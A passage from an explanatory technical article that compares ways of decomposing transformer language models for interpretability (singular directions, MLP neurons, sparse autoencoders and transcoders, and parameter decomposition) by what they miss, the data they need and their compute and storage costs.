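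The method has become less sensitive to its settings, but the importance penalty and two learning rates still usually need careful tuning. The number of parts allowed matters little. If the penalty is too weak, too many parts are active at once, and if it is too strong, the parts reproduce the model badly. The stochastic version's results on toy models with several layers also varied with the random starting values.

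Scale is the other open question. Researchers had previously applied the stochastic version to a single layer of GPT-2 small, so splitting a whole language model was a large step. *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". This seems optimistic, since the method has so far split a model of 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small.

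## What does each method cover, need and cost?

The choice between singular directions, sparse dictionaries (SAEs and transcoders) and parameter decomposition depends on what a researcher wants to know and how much text and computing power they have. The table compares these methods and adds an MLP's own neurons, whose directions can be read directly from the weights.

| Method | Most directions obtainable | Orthogonal? | Data needed to find them | Computation | What it misses |
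|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular directions | the matrix's rank, on each side | yes | none | one standard calculation per matrix | single features, when they overlap or outnumber the rank |
| An MLP's own neurons | one per neuron, often four per dimension | no | none | none | features spread over several neurons |
| Sparse dictionary | as many as the researcher chooses | no | activations from a large body of text | training a new network for each place in the model | rare features, and whatever is in the reconstruction error |
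| Parameter decomposition | as many as the researcher allows, though many may go unused | no | text to run the model on | many runs of the whole model with altered weights | steps the text doesn't call for, and features that a layer only passes on |

### What each method leaves out

The terms of the singular value decomposition add up to the matrix exactly, but so do the terms from splitting it along any other full set of orthogonal input directions, even random ones. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the terms are features. In practice people also ignore most of the terms, as Millidge and Black did when they labelled 40 of the 1,024 in each matrix.

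A dictionary can have a direction for every feature, but it doesn't rebuild the activations exactly. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested published SAEs on MLP outputs. An SAE with about 16,000 latents explained 70% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and one with about 32,000 explained 59% in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The rest is reconstruction error, some of which may come from features that have no latent in the dictionary.

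*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture. It lists measuring how much is missing, and how much that matters, as an open problem. The paper describes an open collection of SAEs and transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to about a million latents each.

Rare features are the hardest to recover. A feature that occurs once in ten million tokens appears about 20 times in 200 million, and a latent for it would hardly lower the average error, so training is unlikely to create one. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that methods drawing on more specialised text, or giving extra weight to badly reconstructed inputs, improve access to rare concepts. But someone has to suspect that a concept is missing before collecting text about it.

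The reconstruction error also complicates tests of the latents that a dictionary does have. Suppose a researcher changes the strengths from z to z′ and gives the model the new reconstruction, b + Dz′, where D holds the dictionary's directions and b is the offset. This changes the feature but also deletes the error, so any effect on the output could come from either. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

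h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

This keeps the error in place. The edited activation may still be one the model would never produce by itself, so a successful edit doesn't prove that the model normally uses the feature that way.

Parameter decomposition splits the weights into parts that, together with a remainder, add up to them exactly, but the few parts judged important for a token only roughly reproduce the model's output.

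### Singular directions as a replacement for dictionaries

In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak make the strongest claim for singular directions over trained dictionaries. They split the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into singular terms. They treat each term's input direction as a detector of a pattern and its output direction as an effector, which carries the meaning that the layer writes in response. They then measure each term's direct contribution to the model's predictions to identify the dominant pathways.

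Xue and Andrzejak argue that dictionaries only approximate the model, while singular terms come from its actual weights. They also report that their method is several orders of magnitude more efficient than methods that need training, which is easy to believe because theirs needs none. Faithfulness to the weights is less impressive because any set of orthogonal axes would have it, as explained above.

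Their measure doesn't test whether the method recovers overlapping features, because an average of several features can contribute as much to a prediction as a single feature. The limit set by the rank still applies.

A fair test would use a model whose features are known, such as the sparse transformer Korznikov and colleagues trained. One could take the singular directions of its MLP output matrix and compute the same average cosine they reported for the SAE and the transcoder. With only 256 directions for 8,192 neurons, the singular directions would probably score poorly on average, but the test would also show which neurons they matched.

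### Neurons against dictionaries

Ye and colleagues compared dictionaries with the MLP's own neurons, which are even simpler than singular directions. Like a transcoder's latents, each neuron reads from one direction (its key) and writes to another (its value), so the tests designed for SAEs also work on neurons. Ye and colleagues ran the tests in *SAEBench* on every layer of five models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B.

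The table gives some of the results for the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. "Ten strongest" keeps only the ten most active of the 9,216 neurons for each token, and "random" is a baseline with random weights.

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | Neurons | Ten strongest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
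| Predicting activations from descriptions | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Separating linked concepts | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer only a limited advantage. The scores for detecting concepts are indeed close, but the random baseline is close too, so the test may be too easy to reveal a difference. The neurons' description scores are closer to the random baseline's than to the SAE's. Keeping only the ten strongest neurons closes most of the gap with the SAE, but ignores 84% of the variance.

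A low absorption score doesn't require good features, because random weights also score almost zero. The neurons' lower scores therefore don't show that they are better than the SAE. The test for separating linked concepts, such as gender and profession, favours the SAE, though Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are highly unstable. The error ranges overlap for most of the measures, so the data don't show a difference on those measures, but they don't show that the methods are equally good either.

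Another test measures whether a method can change one fact about something, such as a country's capital, without changing its other attributes. No method changed the intended fact in more than 1.2% of cases. All of them scored at least 0.94 for leaving the other attributes alone, which is expected of edits that change almost nothing.

One of the researchers also judged 50 features of each kind without knowing where they came from.

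| Source | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The SAE did no better than the neurons here. The transcoder clearly had more readable features, but most of the extra ones responded to surface patterns such as a particular word or punctuation. Small differences are weak evidence because there was one judge and 50 features per source.

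None of these tests measures the recovery of overlapping features. Ye and colleagues came closest when they matched the transcoder's 16,384 output directions against those of the 9,216 neurons. Only 527 pairs had a cosine above 0.9, and for 66% of the transcoder's directions, the best match was below 0.3. They suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons' features into simpler ones or produced features that the layer doesn't have, but acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show which.

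Under superposition, we should expect a poor match even if the transcoder is right. Suppose the layer writes a feature equally through 12 neurons whose output directions are at right angles. The feature's cosine with each of them is then only 0.29, so it would count as unmatched. The threshold is well above chance, since the best of 9,216 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08. Ye and colleagues judged 28% of a sample of the unmatched transcoder features to be conceptual, so at least some of them look meaningful, but that isn't enough to show that the layer writes them, because dictionaries trained on random networks can also score well.

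### What text is needed for

The singular directions of a weight matrix are computed from the weights alone, so they don't depend on what text a researcher has collected. If a model had learned to respond to a phrase that appears in no available text, the weights for that response would still be in the matrix, though the singular directions might mix them with other features.

The weights alone don't show how much the model uses a direction, however. For inputs x, the average squared size of what the kth singular term writes is

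sₖ² × (the average of (vₖ·x)²)

The first factor comes from the matrix, but the second depends on the inputs, so a direction with a small singular value can matter a great deal, as some did in Pythia's attention heads.

Finding directions doesn't require data, but working out what they represent and which ones matter can. Directions can be named without text by listing the tokens closest to each one, but these lists are unreliable in early layers. Xue and Andrzejak need inputs to measure contributions to predictions, and *Beyond Components* trains a separate set of weights on prompts for each task to learn which directions matter.

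In some matrices, even finding useful directions seems to take data. Manvi and Tajreen had to change their method for two of the seven kinds of matrix in Gemma-2-2B. One of these, in the MLP, produces values that the model then multiplies by the output of a separate "gate". Blocks of the raw matrix failed their tests, so they first multiplied each row by the average value of its gate over a sample of text:

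W* = diag(ḡ)W

where ḡ lists the average gate values. For the value matrices in the attention layers, they fitted a new linear map to recorded activations and decomposed that. With these changes, both kinds of matrix passed in all 26 layers. But the resulting directions depend on the sample of Wikipedia text, so they no longer come from the weights alone.

A dictionary depends on the text it is trained on. McDougall and colleagues trained theirs on text like that used to train Gemma 3. For the chat versions of the models, they continued training these dictionaries on the models' own responses to prompts from two public collections of conversations. They reused the dictionaries because earlier work had found that most latents carry over from a base model to its chat version. A dictionary can therefore remain useful when the text changes, but both kinds of text here are fairly common, so this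 is little evidence about rare subjects.

Parameter decomposition also needs text, though no labels. If a model can handle Portuguese but the sample contains none, the weights for Portuguese would still be part of the total. But the training penalties would do almost nothing to separate them from other unused weights, because the model doesn't need them for any text in the sample. In one experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues counted a part as in use only if it was active at least once in a million tokens, so a step that the model needs less often wouldn't appear in that count.

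### Computation and storage

The cost of a singular value decomposition is easy to estimate. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is larger, a standard algorithm takes about 6mn² + 20n³ operations. An MLP matrix often has m = 4n, which gives 44n³. Passing one token through the same matrix takes about 8n² operations. Decomposing the matrix is therefore as much arithmetic as passing 5.5n tokens through it, or about 5,600 tokens for GPT-2 medium and 12,700 for Gemma-2-2B. (The decomposition makes less efficient use of a graphics processor, so it takes somewhat longer than these figures suggest.)

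Testing can easily take more computation than decomposing a matrix. Manvi and Tajreen ran Gemma-2-2B on 86,109 tokens and sampled 16,384 of them for their scores. Passing all 86,109 tokens through just one of the model's full MLP matrices takes nearly seven times as much arithmetic as decomposing that matrix.

Training a dictionary takes far more compute than decomposing a weight matrix. McDougall and colleagues used batches of 4,096 activations and gradually raised the sparsity penalty over the first 50,000 steps, so this stage alone took about 205 million activations. For an SAE with 16,384 latents on a 2,304-dimensional residual stream, that would take roughly 100,000 times the arithmetic of decomposing one MLP matrix of the same model. This rough estimate leaves out the compute needed to run the model and obtain the activations. It makes Xue and Andrzejak's efficiency claim look plausible.

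Published figures for whole collections are larger still, though they measure different things. For the first Gemma Scope, which covered Gemma 2 models, Google DeepMind (2024) reported using about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, saving about 20 pebibytes of activations, and producing hundreds of billions of SAE parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion trained parameters. That is over 20 times the combined total of about 44 billion parameters in the five sizes of Gemma 3 it covers, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

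Storage grows quickly because activations take up much more space than text. One activation from a stream of 2,304 dimensions takes about 4.6 kilobytes at two bytes per number, while the token itself is usually a few letters. The collection for Gemma 3 has SAEs at three places in every layer and transcoders for every MLP.

These costs also limit coverage. The SAEs with a million latents exist only for the residual stream, at four layers of each model. McDougall and colleagues also trained transcoders that span all layers at once, but only for the two smallest models. The number of parameters in these transcoders grows with the square of the number of layers. Ye and colleagues had no transcoder for Llama-3.1-8B, and say that training transcoders for every layer of a 9-billion-parameter model is too expensive for an academic budget.

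Once a company has released a dictionary, others only need to download and run it. Researchers who work on Gemma 3 can therefore avoid the main expense, which is training the dictionary, but those who have just trained a new model still have to pay for it.

Parameter decomposition has so far been tried on much smaller models, so its compute and storage needs are hard to compare with those of the Gemma collections. The matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues split hold about 28 million of their model's 67 million parameters, and storing the parts takes over four times as many numbers (by calculation). Every training step also runs the whole model several times, because the search for damaging strengths requires extra runs.

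### Which method suits which task

Singular directions are a sensible first step for an attention head that seems to have a narrow job, or for a connection between two such heads. Franco and colleagues give reasons to expect the directions to match features in these cases, and calculating them takes almost no compute. It helps to look at all 64 directions, not just those with the largest singular values, and to run the head on some relevant prompts to see which ones it uses. For an MLP, the neurons are a starting point that takes equally little compute, and their directions aren't forced to be orthogonal.

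A sparse dictionary is the better tool for discovering features nobody has thought of, especially if somebody has already trained one for the model. But researchers should check important latents on new text and, where possible, in a second dictionary trained from a different initialization.

A dictionary may be unnecessary when the concept is already known and examples are available. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test of two methods for making Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Directions calculated from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach using SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap, but the simpler method takes little enough effort to try first. Multiplying a matrix that reads the stream by the resulting direction f then shows what that matrix does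 with the concept, without any decomposition.

Parameter decomposition is best suited to studying how a model's weights carry out a computation. It can follow a step that is spread over several heads, which is hard to do with the singular directions of single heads or with ordinary SAEs. For now, it is practical mainly for small models and for researchers who have the resources to tune it.
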